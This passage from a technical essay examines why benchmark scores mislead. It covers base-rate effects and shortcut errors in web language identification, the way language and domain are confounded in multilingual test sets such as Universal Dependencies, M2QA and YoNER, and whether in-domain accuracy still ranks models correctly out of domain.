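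The crawl used smaller models. A trial with 648 languages produced very noisy text, so the researchers ran a 224-language model over about 100 billion documents to study the errors. That model had a median F1 of 96.8 percent on held-out data. They discarded every sentence whose label differed from the most common label in its document.

People who spoke each language, or a closely related one, then judged samples of 100 to 1,000 sentences from the collected text in 17 languages. The median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5 percent. The sample for Divehi, the language of the Maldives, was 98.8 percent correct, partly because no other language uses its script. The figure was 49 percent for Twi, 5 percent for Oromo and 1 percent for Zhuang, and the sample for Guinea-Bissau Creole contained no Creole. The 17 languages were not a random selection, so the median is not an estimate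 for all lesser-used languages.

### How rarity lowers precision

Part of this collapse would have happened even if the classifier had worked exactly as well on the web as on the test data. Let x be the share of all lines that are in the target language, r the classifier's recall on that language, and f its false positive rate, the share of lines in other languages that it wrongly gives this label. Then

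precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f).

Suppose a test set has 1,000 lines in each of 1,000 languages, and a classifier identifies one of those languages with 95 percent recall and a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. Suppose also that one line in a million on the web is in that language. The table shows the classifier's results in both settings, each with 1,000 lines in that language.

| | Balanced test | Web |
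|---|---|---|
| Lines in the language | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lines in other languages | 999,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Correctly given the label | 950 | 950 |
| Wrongly given the label | 100 | 100,000 |
| Precision | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 92.7% | 1.9% |

The classifier is the same in both columns and finds the same 950 lines. The number of false positives grows with the amount of other text, and the web has a thousand times more of it for every line in the target language. The odds that a labelled line is right equal the odds that a random line is in the language, multiplied by r/f, which is 9,500 here. If the odds for a random line are 1 to 999, the odds that a labelled line is right are about 9.5 to 1 in favour. If the odds for a random line are 1 to 999,999, they are about 105 to 1 against.

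The false positive rate in this example is not unrealistically high. *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2023) reported an average rate of 0.033 percent for the first version of OpenLID, on a test with similar numbers of lines in each of 201 languages.

To reach 90 percent precision on the web, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about one in ten million, which the balanced test could not confirm. A classifier that wrongly assigns this language to three lines in a million would still have a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on the test's 999,000 lines in other languages. On the web, its precision would be about 24 percent, so about three-quarters of the lines it labeled as this language would be wrong.

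The false positive rate can also change with the mix of other languages. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 percent of English lines as Nigerian Pidgin, which is close to English, but never mislabels lines in other languages as Pidgin. In the balanced test, this causes 50 errors, a false positive rate of 0.005 percent and, with 95 percent recall, a precision of 95 percent. If half of all web lines are English, the false positive rate is 2.5 percent, 500 times higher. Caswell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall and false positive rates, ideally with a separate false positive rate for major languages such as English.

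### Errors that clean test data do not reveal

The calculation assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on web text as on the test data. The Google crawl contained many kinds of text that the training and test data lacked, and the classifier tended to label each kind as a particular language. About 93 percent of the text it labeled Dimli contained HTML code. About 91 percent of the text it labeled Varhadi came from PDF files that had turned into gibberish on conversion. In 72 percent of the text it labeled Lambadi, people had put spaces between the letters, l i k e  t h i s, which breaks up the sequences that an n-gram model relies on.

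Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, has almost nothing in common with English, yet most of the corpus collected for it was English. The sequence "essa" is the fifth most common four-letter sequence in Oromo, and half of the collected sentences contained the English word "essay" at least three times. When "essa" appeared often enough, it outweighed everything else in the sentence, and the classifier labeled the sentence Oromo. In clean text, "essa" is a fair clue to Oromo, so relying on this shortcut improves scores on a held-out test.

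Related languages caused two other kinds of error. The classifier may mislabel text in a language common on the web as a rare relative, such as English as Nigerian Pidgin. It may also mislabel text in a language missing from its list as a related language that is on the list. Most of the text labelled Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because the model had learned those languages only in Cyrillic.

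Having its own script does not guarantee that a language will be identified correctly in web text. Any classifier can identify Cherokee perfectly on clean test data, but only 16 percent of the Cherokee web corpus was Cherokee, because people online decorate English text with Cherokee characters that resemble Latin letters.

Several of these weaknesses remain in widely used identifiers. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) tested four identifiers, including GlotLID and OpenLID, on sentences they had labelled almost perfectly, after changing how the sentences were written. Three of the four had an F1 of 0 on English with spaces between the letters, and the fourth had 0.12. All four scored 0 on Kazakh in Arabic script. Removing accents from Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese lowered scores much less, and most stayed above 0.80. Because a program made the changes, the results show that the weaknesses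 exist but not how often web text triggers them.

### Filtering the collected text

Caswell and colleagues tried three ways to clean the corpora. The simplest kept a sentence only if at least 20 percent of its words appeared in a word list for the language. This removed most of the English from the Oromo corpus and raised its precision from 5 to 78 percent. Precision for Swiss German stayed at 2 percent, presumably because it shares many words with standard German.

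For such cases the researchers listed about 100 words per language that were common in that language but rare on the web as a whole, and kept sentences containing at least one of them. "Wetin" (what), for example, distinguishes Nigerian Pidgin from English. Of the three methods, this one did best on Guarani, raising precision from 4 to 44 percent.

The third method was a larger neural network, a transformer, that learned to identify languages while also training on the noisy crawled text. Filtering the first model's output with it raised median precision from 5.5 to 71.2 percent. These published medians match the individual results only when Cherokee is left out. With all 17 languages, they are 6.0 and 60.3 percent. Precision stayed low for some languages, including Chuvash (5 percent) and Swiss German (16 percent).

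On clean held-out data, the transformer scored only slightly higher than the model it corrected, with a mean F1 of 97.5 against 96.1 percent on the 212 languages they shared. A developer comparing those scores would hardly have expected the share of correct sentences on the web to rise from 5.5 to 71.2 percent. The higher figure reflects both models, because a wrong sentence had to get past both to stay in the corpus. The rise multiplies the odds that a sentence is correct by about 42, which a second filter can achieve if it keeps nearly every correct sentence and lets through about one wrong sentence in 40. Nobody could measure how many correct sentences the filters lost on the web, since nobody knew how many there were, so the reported recall comes from the clean test data.

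### GlotLID on six kinds of text

Until *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), no large, noisy test set represented web text in many languages. To build one, more than 80 volunteers, mostly language researchers, marked the lines written in their own languages in documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The dataset has 373,230 lines in 109 languages. Common Crawl's announcement of the dataset, also titled *CommonLID* (2026), gives examples of lines that existing identifiers get wrong. For instance, an identifier labelled a French list of rating categories for holiday lodgings, such as cleanliness and comfort, as Maltese.

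Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran eight identifiers on this set and five others. GlotLID covered the most languages and did best overall. The table shows GlotLID's macro-averaged F1, in percent, on the languages in each set that it has labels for.

| Test set | Kind of text | Languages | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | Translated Wikimedia articles | 204 | 96.5 |
| Bibles | Bible translations | 927 | 93.0 |
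| SmolSent | Translated English web sentences | 67 | 91.4 |
| Social media | Posts | 62 | 85.8 |
| UDHR | Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 366 | 84.4 |
| CommonLID | Original web lines | 96 | 68.6 |

CLD2, an older Google program trained on web pages, had the highest score on CommonLID, 79.3. That was 8.5 points below its FLORES+ score of 87.8, while GlotLID's score dropped 28 points. However, CLD2 covers only 68 of the CommonLID languages, generally the better-resourced ones.

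The 28-point loss combines the domain gap with differences in language coverage, because each row of the table averages over a different set of languages. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) shows how much coverage can matter. GlotLID scored 93.3 on FLORES-200, an earlier version of FLORES+, and 64.6 on SMOL, a collection in 111 low-resource languages. On just the languages GlotLID supports, it scored 95.7 and 87.1, which reduces the loss from 29 points to 9. Unsupported languages do not explain every low score, since GlotLID scored 71.8 on tweets in six fairly well-resourced languages, all of which it supports.

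Small language classes probably also lower scores on CommonLID. Uzbek has 43,189 lines and Polish has one, and 13 languages have fewer than ten. If an identifier labels the single Polish line correctly but also labels three of the other 373,229 lines Polish, its precision on Polish is 25 percent and its F1 is 40. On FLORES+, which has 997 lines per language, the same three mistakes would leave F1 at 99.8. The macro-average gives Polish as much weight as Uzbek, so the base-rate effect again accounts for part of the loss on CommonLID, though how much is unclear.

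Another limitation probably has the opposite effect, making recall look better than it is on the web at large. Volunteers could not search the whole web for lines in, say, Ligurian, so the researchers used fastText's own identifier, OpenLID and GlotLID to pick documents for them. They also added documents from MADLAD-400, a collection sorted by a different identifier. Volunteers never saw text that all of these identifiers had missed. The three identifiers that picked documents were also among the eight under test.

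Some of the labels are doubtful. Only 12.9 percent of the lines had more than one annotator, and annotators disagreed on 3.2 percent of those, most often between two kinds of Arabic. One line about religious freedom in Xinjiang is labeled Uzbek, so GlotLID's answer of Uyghur counts as an error. The line appears to be Uyghur in Latin letters, in which case GlotLID was right. The scoring can also count an answer as wrong when the annotator chose a broad label such as "Arabic" and the identifier returned a narrower one, such as "Modern Standard Arabic".

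### Languages whose only training text is religious

For most of the languages in GlotLID's long tail, the Bible is the only training text. Bible translations cover more than a thousand languages, and these languages have no other reliably labelled digital text. Their test data therefore come from the same source as their training data, so a high score shows mainly that the identifier recognises biblical text in the language. This explains much of the 93.0 on Bibles in the table, where most of the 927 languages belong to this group.

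*GlotLID* (2023), the paper that introduced the identifier, warns that testing it on the collection it was trained on often means testing it on the same domain, and that many Bible translations do not reflect how people use the language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently evaluate identifiers meaningfully for the languages with the least data. They also cite evidence that GlotLID favours religious text when it sorts web pages, as one would expect if it had learned to use religious vocabulary to recognise those languages. A corpus collected with GlotLID would then contain a larger share of religious text than the web does in that language, and a language model trained on it would inherit the imbalance.

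Test scores can be higher for languages with less data. Burchell and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between the number of training lines for a language and OpenLID's F1 on FLORES-200. Some of the least-resourced languages had perfect scores, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test domains for those languages. Languages with more varied training data sometimes scored lower but may well be identified more reliably in text from other domains.

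The reverse happened with Yue Chinese, where the F1 was 0.006. Most of the training text was colloquial, while the test text was formal. OpenLID labelled nearly all the test sentences as Chinese in traditional characters. Four native speakers who looked at the data could not confidently tell the two apart in formal writing either, so the low score was partly due to the test set.

Exact overlap between training and test data can have a similar effect. Franc, a language identifier trained on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, scored 95.9 on translations of the Declaration, the best of the eight identifiers, but 61.3 on CommonLID.

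Losses can be small when a language has labelled text from more than one source. *From N-grams to Pre-trained Multilingual Models For Language Identification* (2024) fine-tuned pretrained multilingual models to tell South African languages apart using one text collection, Vuk, and tested them on another, NCHLT. Performance dropped by only 4 to 5 percent. The training method in *ConLID* (2025) may also help. It moves texts in the same language closer together in the model's internal representation and texts in different languages further apart. This improved results by 6.8 points on languages with data from diverse domains, compared with 3.2 points on low-resource languages.

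### Large language models as identifiers

GPT-5 scored lower than GlotLID, a fastText classifier, even though large language models are trained on far more varied text and might be expected to do better outside the Bible. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues gave GPT-5 and three other OpenAI models about 15,000 lines sampled from all the test sets, with no examples to learn from. On 76 languages that most identifiers support, GPT-5 had an F1 of 91.8 percent and GlotLID 93.5. On African languages, the scores were 66.6 and 90.6, a gap of 24 points, though the paper's discussion gives it as 30. Over 1,351 languages, GPT-5 scored 70.3 and GlotLID 90.0.

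This comparison favours GlotLID, because the sample includes Bible text, which GlotLID trained on for many of these languages. It does not show which of the two would do better on ordinary web pages in a language with little data. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. However, large language models need orders of magnitude more computing power than GlotLID, which labels about 3,100 lines a second on a laptop and would take about a year to label 100 billion lines at that speed.

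### Closely related languages

Average scores over hundreds of languages can hide errors among a few similar ones. People who inspected HPLT 3.0, which had been sorted by language with OpenLID's second version, found that half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin script. That version covered Serbian only in Cyrillic, the same flaw that had filled the Uyghur corpus with Kazakh. The label for Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy, had become what Fedorova and colleagues call a "trash bin" for text the identifier could not place.

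OpenLID-v3 added Serbian in Latin script and a label for text that is not in any language, and merged some varieties that earlier versions had confused. Fedorova and colleagues found that it and GlotLID performed similarly well on FLORES+ and UDHR, but both did much worse on harder data for related languages. For Danish, OpenLID-v3 had a precision of 99.3 percent and a recall of 99.2 percent on FLORES+, but only 81.8 and 83.8 percent on SLIDE, a set of clean sentences drawn mostly from the Scandinavian languages. A change in base rates can lower precision but not recall, so the 15-point drop in recall must come from the sentences themselves, some of which may be too short to tell Danish from Norwegian.

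On texts by about 123 Twitter users writing in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, OpenLID-v3 recognised 31 percent of the Serbian users and GlotLID 24 percent. In a test on parliamentary debates, only 11.6 percent of the sentences that OpenLID-v3 labelled Bosnian were in Bosnian. That figure is low in large part because only 153 of the 2,600 sentences were Bosnian. If the three languages had been equally common, it would have been about 52 percent, given the same recall (48 percent) and false positive rate (22 percent). Some sentences had no feature that would let even a native speaker identify the language.

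Fedorova and colleagues also tried keeping a text only when OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID gave it the same language label. On three Romance languages of Italy, this raised precision from 96.5 percent for OpenLID-v3 alone to 98.5 percent but lowered recall from 74.2 to 69.0 percent. For the Twitter users, the two labels never matched, so the rule would have kept nothing. The HPLT project still adopted the rule for its next collection, HPLT 4.0, because it gave the lowest false positive rates on the broad benchmarks.

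## Why testing more languages does not mean testing more domains

For many of the languages in the identification tests, the Bible was the only source of labelled text. Multilingual tests of other tasks often have the same weakness, though it is harder to notice. If the text for each language comes from one source, a score averaged over 50 languages covers only 50 pairs of a language and a source, so it doesn't show that the system works in general.

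### One source per language

Suppose a developer trains a part-of-speech tagger on English news, Yoruba Bible passages and Turkish talks, and tests it on held-out text from the same three sources. The table gives made-up accuracies, in percent, for every pair of language and domain. The test measures only the three on the diagonal: 95 for English, 90 for Yoruba and 82 for Turkish.

| | News | Bible | Talks |
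|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 88 | 85 |
| Yoruba | 75 | 90 | 68 |
| Turkish | 88 | 84 | 82 |

The developer reports a macro-average of 89 percent, but the average is 81 on the six language-domain pairs the developer did not test. In the reported scores, Yoruba is 8 points ahead of Turkish, yet the tagger does 13 points better on Turkish news than on Yoruba news and 14 points better on Turkish talks than on Yoruba talks. Nobody can tell from the three reported scores whether the tagger has trouble with Turkish or with talks, because language and domain are confounded, meaning they change together.

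Adding languages to a test does not show how domain affects accuracy if each language has only one source. Each new language adds one score, but also one new unknown, which is how hard that language is for the system. With 100 languages and five domains, there are 500 language-domain pairs, and a test with one source per language covers 100 of them.

Universal Dependencies publishes treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their grammatical analyses, and uses one annotation scheme for all languages. Its *Download UD treebanks* page lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release, but the source material can differ from one language to another. The Afrikaans treebank consists of public government documents, the Abaza treebank comes from a corpus of speech, the Ancient Hebrew treebank contains parts of the Bible, and both Akkadian treebanks consist of royal inscriptions.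 If a parser does badly on Abaza, the reason could be the language, the small amount of training data, or the use of speech rather than written text.

The project's genre labels help only a little. In *How Universal is Genre in Universal Dependencies?*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2021) studied an earlier release with 200 treebanks in 114 languages. It used 18 genre labels, none of them officially defined. About 36 percent of the treebanks had a single genre, and the others listed between two and ten. Only 26 of the 200 treebanks marked which sentences belonged to which genre, so researchers could not compute a separate score per genre for most of the treebanks that listed several. News and non-fiction made up more than half of the collection.

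Choenni and colleagues warn that data for low-resource languages is more likely to come from unusual domains, such as speech, grammar examples and the Bible. They describe Yoruba and Wolof as having only Bible text, but the current Universal Dependencies treebanks are more mixed. The *UD Yoruba YTB* page lists Bible and Wikipedia text, though only 317 sentences. The *UD Wolof WTB* page is labelled "bible" and "wiki", but its description also mentions fiction, biography and news, from four websites. The training, development and test sets each draw on all four websites, so the test set is varied but still in-domain.

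### Translated texts and natural texts

Developers can break the link between language and domain by translating the same texts into every language to make a parallel test set. If a system does worse on one language than another in such a set, the subject matter can't be the reason. One example is FLORES+, the translated Wikimedia text from the language identification tests. Its English originals come from news, children's books and travel guides, and researchers mainly use it to test translation systems. Universal Dependencies also has a parallel part, which in 2021 held 20 treebanks with 500 news and 500 Wikipedia sentences each.

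Parallel sets are therefore good for answering questions about languages. Using their translated tests, Choenni and colleagues found that the languages in the original tests represented other high-resource languages fairly well, but led to overestimates of up to 7 percent in the models' ability on low-resource languages. Testing more languages corrected that error.

A parallel test set, which contains the same sentences in every language, covers only one domain or a small mixture of domains. If a system loses 20 points outside Wikimedia text, testing it on Wikimedia text translated into 200 languages will not reveal the loss. Translated sentences also tend to keep the patterns of the original language, which can make it easier for a model to carry over what it learned from English, and they leave out what people say only in their own language. Choenni and colleagues cite a finding that models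 understood "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" but failed on a similar Indonesian proverb about bamboo shoots and their clump.

Test sets written originally in each language avoid these problems but again confound language with domain. This matters most in zero-shot transfer, where developers fine-tune a model on labelled data in only one language, usually English, and test it in another. Suppose a tagger trained on English news scores 95 percent on English news and 70 percent on Yoruba Bible text. If it would score 90 percent on Yoruba news, the change of language lowers the score by 5 points and the change of domain by 20. If it would score 72 percent on Yoruba news, the language lowers it by 23 points and the domain by 2. In the first case the developer should probably add text from other genres, and in the second, Yoruba text. Without a score on Yoruba news or the English Bible,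 the developer can't tell which case applies.

### Three languages crossed with three domains

Separating the effect of language from the effect of domain requires a test with several domains in each of several languages. *M2QA* (Engländer, Sterz and colleagues, 2024) is such a test for question answering in German, Turkish and Chinese. For each language, it includes product reviews, news and creative writing, all originally written in that language. Crowdworkers wrote 1,500 questions for each of the nine language-domain pairs, 13,500 in total. For 60 percent of the questions, the system has to copy the shortest piece of the passage that gives the answer. The other 40 percent have no answer in the passage, and the system has to recognise this.

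The table shows how GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored on the questions that have answers. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The model is long out of date, but the way its scores vary is still instructive.

| | Creative writing | Product reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 37.7 | 42.2 | 55.5 |
| Turkish | 44.3 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Chinese | 48.2 | 40.5 | 49.3 |

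GPT-3.5 did better in Turkish than in German in all three domains. But a test made of German news, Turkish creative writing and Chinese reviews would have put German 11 points ahead of Turkish. This test would confound language with domain, as in the made-up table, but here the scores are real.

The effect of domain also depended on the language. Scores on reviews were 13 points higher than on creative writing in Turkish but 8 points lower in Chinese. Adding the 13 points from Turkish to the Chinese creative writing score would give a prediction of 61 on Chinese reviews, which is 21 points too high. So it isn't enough to measure the domain gap in one language and the language gap in one domain, then add them.

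Some of this variation comes from the texts and questions, which differ in every cell. The German "creative writing" texts are books from Project Gutenberg, mostly old ones, while the Turkish and Chinese texts are stories from the website Wattpad. The low German score may therefore reflect the age of the prose.

Engländer and colleagues also found an apparent domain gap that had little to do with domain. They fine-tuned XLM-R on English questions about Wikipedia, and it scored 39.7 on Chinese news but 0.1 on Chinese creative writing. Chinese doesn't need spaces between words, and the creative texts had none, whereas the news texts did. XLM-R had learned from English to pick answers with spaces around them, so on the creative texts it returned the whole passage or no answer at all. The standard scoring program also splits answers at spaces, which lowered the scores further. When the researchers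 split the answers into Chinese words for scoring and inserted spaces into all the texts, XLM-R scored 28.4 on news and 25.2 on creative writing. A gap of 40 points had shrunk to 3, partly because the new spacing hurt the news score. (The Chinese row in the table uses the corrected scoring.)

### Six kinds of Yoruba text

Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, organisations and places in a text. Its main datasets for African languages, the MasakhaNER collections, cover more than 20 languages, but all the text is news. *YoNER* (Falola, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) added five domains for one of these languages, Yoruba: the Bible, blogs, films, radio and Wikipedia. Three native speakers labelled about 5,000 sentences.

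Falola and colleagues then trained nine models on 6,877 sentences of Yoruba news and tested them on all six domains. The table's first column gives the F1 of the model with the best average, a multilingual model adapted to African languages. The second column gives its F1 when the training data included 200 sentences from each of the five new domains.

| Test domain | Trained on news | Trained on data from the new domains |
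|---|---|---|
| News | 88.0 | |
| Wikipedia | 77.9 | 79.6 |
| Bible | 77.2 | 89.6 |
| Radio | 70.5 | 90.8 |
| Blogs | 59.1 | 76.1 |
| Films | 50.7 | 53.7 |

On Yoruba, the news-trained model averaged 67.1 across the five new domains, 21 points below its score of 88 on news. A news-only benchmark would have included only the news score.

The second column helps distinguish a domain gap from a hard domain. On radio, training data from the new domains raised F1 by 20 points, to above the original news score, so most of the loss there came from the mismatch between training and test text. On films it added only 3 points. Film dialogue contains few names, and the annotators often disagreed about which words belonged to a name (agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.30), so the test itself partly explains the low score there.

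The study also compared a change of domain with a change of language. Training on 14,900 sentences of English news gave an average score of 64.9 in Yoruba, while training on the smaller set of Yoruba news gave 70.6. Falola and colleagues conclude that transfer to a new domain is easier within a language than from another language. The 70.6 average includes the score on Yoruba news, where the model was in-domain, so the advantage of Yoruba training data on the new domains alone was probably smaller than 5.7 points.

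Earlier work on parsing supports this. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues cite a study by Stymne (2020) of spoken and Twitter text, in which training data in the right language gave the best results, whatever its genre. Among data in other languages, data in the right genre worked better. A developer with a small budget should therefore probably look for text in the target language first. But that advice is about choosing training data, and the Yoruba news score is still not a fair estimate for Yoruba blogs, where the same model scored 29 points lower.

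### When a benchmark understates a system

The benchmark scores in these examples were too high for other uses, but a benchmark score can also be too low. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, studied translation between English and Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. They fine-tuned NLLB, a multilingual translation model, on about 38,000 sentences from recorded Jinghpaw narratives and 3,000 example sentences from a dictionary. Then they tested it on held-out narratives, 222 sentences of dialogue from a language textbook, and FLORES+.

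The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

| | Narratives | Dialogue | FLORES+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.29 | 16.66 | 13.95 | 10.97 |
| After fine-tuning | 12.95 | 23.49 | 5.41 | 13.95 |

A developer who looked only at FLORES+ would have rejected the fine-tuned model. The average gain of 3 points is hardly more useful, since it hides a gain of almost 11 on narratives and a loss of more than 8 on FLORES+. Translation into Jinghpaw showed the same pattern.

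The test narratives come from the same collection as most of the training data, so the gain on them is an in-domain result and should be discounted like any other. The 7-point gain on dialogue is better evidence, though the test is small and the same linguist compiled the narratives, the dictionary and the textbook.

The drop on FLORES+ is hard to interpret because the Jinghpaw side of the test is poor. A native speaker checked the first 50 sentences and judged only one correct. Thirteen had errors that made them unusable. An English sentence about police balancing traffic with the right to protest had become, in Jinghpaw, an instruction to organise the houses that blocked the road. When a system translates such a sentence into English, even a perfect translation will not match the reference. Jinghpaw was by far the worst of the four languages that Taguchi and colleagues examined. Of 50 sentences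 in each of the others, 34 were correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi and 12 in South Azerbaijani. Only one person judged each language.

Some of the trouble came from the choice of English texts. The Jinghpaw annotator knew of no accepted term for a "pit stop" in motor racing, and no native word for "spring", since the region does not have four seasons. The Japanese translators put sentences from written articles into the polite style of conversation and television news, which changed their genre. A parallel set may therefore have the same content in every language but differ in genre.

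### How many tests each language has

Many languages probably have too few tests for anyone to separate the effect of the language from that of the domain. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 benchmarks, made up of 242 datasets in 219 languages. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in 19 or more datasets. The paper reports that 36 percent of the languages appear in only one (the abstract says one benchmark, the body one dataset). However, it also gives a nearly identical percentage alongside a count of 48 out of 219 languages, which would be 22 percent, so the true share is uncertain. Either way, dozens of languages have no second dataset to compare a result with.

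The range of tasks is just as uneven. The survey sorted tasks into 15 categories, such as translation, reasoning and coding. The ten best-resourced languages had tests in a median of 14 categories, while the 160 low-resource languages typically had tests in one to three. For the languages with the fewest resources, translation and text classification made up more than half of the tests.

Uppadhyay and colleagues counted languages and tasks but not domains, though their figures on translation give some idea of the domains. With each dataset counted once for every language it covers, 56 percent of the entries were translations from English, 36 percent were original texts and 8 percent were partial adaptations. Original texts made up about 40 percent of the entries for the best-resourced languages and about 20 percent for the least-resourced ones. If a language's only test is a translation,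 that test covers the same domain as the English original.

Translating a test can also carry overlap between training and test data into other languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models that had seen the English version of a test got inflated scores on its translations. They looked for such exposure by comparing seven recent models' results on original test items and on paraphrases of them. They found signs of it in 68 percent of model-language combinations on PAWS-X, a translated test from 2019, but in 1 percent on INCLUDE and none on MILU, two newer tests. Another model writes the paraphrases, and it does so less reliably in low-resource languages, so a low figure for those languages may only mean that the check missed exposure.

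### What an average over languages can show

Let A(l, d) be a system's accuracy in language l on domain d, and let d(l) be the domain of the test text for that language. The macro-average over L languages is

M = [A(1, d(1)) + A(2, d(2)) + … + A(L, d(L))] / L.

If each d(l) is also the domain of the training data for that language, and the system is on average g points less accurate on other domains across the languages, then M overstates its accuracy on other domains by g points, however large L is. If the languages are a random sample and accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of M falls from 1.4 points with 50 languages to 0.7 with 200, but an average domain gap of 8 points stays at 8. Enlarging a test set drawn from one newspaper also reduces sampling error without reducing the domain gap.

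A macro-average is still useful for comparing two systems on identical test sets, because it shows which one did better on average across those pairs of language and domain. If the test set is parallel, the scores for each language also allow a comparison between languages, as long as the translations are equally good.

The average can't show how well a system handles other text in any one language, and its value depends on which sources go into it. In discourse parsing, an average over all the training corpora hid more than half of the loss on new genres. The average can hide more as a test adds languages. Suppose the developer in the made-up example adds 20 languages that have only Bible text, and the tagger scores 90 percent on the Bible and 75 percent on news in each of them. The reported average, now over 23 languages instead of three, rises from 89 to 89.9 percent, while the average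 on news, which nobody measures, falls from 86 to 76.4 percent.

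## Whether in-domain scores still pick the best system

An in-domain score that is too high can lead a developer to release a system that is not good enough. Choosing the wrong system is a separate harm, and the first does not imply the second. Suppose tagger f scores 95 percent on its training newspaper and tagger g scores 92. If both lose 15 points on tweets, they score 80 and 77 there. The newspaper scores were much too high for tweets, but a developer who used them to choose f chose correctly. If f loses 15 points and g only 10, the scores on tweets are 80 and 82, and f was the wrong choice. In general, for a training source S and another source T,

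A_f(T) − A_g(T) = [A_f(S) − A_g(S)] − [gap of f − gap of g],

so the order flips when f's domain gap exceeds g's by more than f's in-domain lead. The closer two systems are in-domain, the less it takes. Among the three closely matched detectors of machine-written academic text, the one in last place on familiar data came first on the new domain, by almost 10 points.

### Why the order often holds

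Recht and colleagues found a large drop in accuracy with almost no change in order when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set. The model in first place fell to third and the model in fourth rose to first, but their original scores differed by only 0.4 points, and both scored 72.2 percent on the new photographs. Further down, a model called ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line fits the results well:

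new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scores 70 percent on the old photographs should score 57.5 percent on the new ones, and a model that scores 80 percent should score 68.6. When the experiment was repeated on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one. A model at 90 percent on the old CIFAR-10 test loses 10.6 points on the new one, while a model at 98 percent loses 5.1.

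The slopes also show that the later models lost the least accuracy, which is evidence against the common suspicion that old benchmarks give inflated scores because researchers keep tuning on the same test images. Researchers had done so for almost a decade, and if that explained the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because they had gone through more of the tuning.

A rebuilt test set is only a mild change of source. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021; not the Miller who wrote on error bars) studied larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, on five image collections and tested each model both in-domain and out-of-domain. For satellite images, the in-domain data came from 2002 to 2013 and the out-of-domain test from 2016 to 2018. For wildlife camera photographs, the out-of-domain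 test came from cameras at new locations.

Before plotting the results, they converted each accuracy to a probit, the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 99 percent becomes 2.33, so the scale stretches out near 100 percent, where each further point is harder to gain. On this scale the models of most collections fell close to one line,

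probit(out-of-domain accuracy) = a × probit(in-domain accuracy) + b.

The line relating in-domain to out-of-domain scores accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation between 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4 percent of the variation between 162 models on the satellite images. To predict a new model's out-of-domain score, a developer has to know the line's slope a and intercept b, which means testing some models on labelled data from both sources. Picking the best model from in-domain scores requires only that a is positive.

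Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which such a line appears. There are two equally common classes. The examples of one form a cloud around a centre μ in a space with d dimensions, the examples of the other form a cloud around −μ, and both clouds have spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier sorts the points along some direction θ, and the probit of its accuracy is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). In the new domain, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. The probit of the accuracy there is

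(α/γ) × (in-domain probit) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the last term is close to zero. All the classifiers therefore lie close to a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, in-domain accuracies of 80, 90 and 99 percent correspond to 72.2, 81.5 and 94.8 percent outside the domain, so the in-domain scores are all too high but still rank the classifiers correctly.

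The derivation requires Δ to be unrelated to θ, and shortcuts violate that condition. If training has turned θ towards a cue that stops working in the new domain, the last term is large, and it is largest for the classifiers that relied on the cue most.

Pretraining also affected the relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. In-domain scores can therefore rank models correctly within each group but mislead when comparing models across groups. The line for models trained from scratch also fit loosely, accounting for only 54 percent of the variation.

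Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a much more distant comparison in *ImageNot*, using a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. They trained the main ImageNet network designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. This is good evidence that a benchmark can identify the better design for developers who will retrain it on their own data, but not evidence about systems trained on one source and used on another, because they trained every design on the new source.

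### Where the order fails

In the same study, Miller and colleagues found a clear exception in Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to decide whether an image contains tumour. The out-of-domain images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and stains and scans its samples differently. Models with 95 percent in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on images from the new hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the in-domain score more informative.

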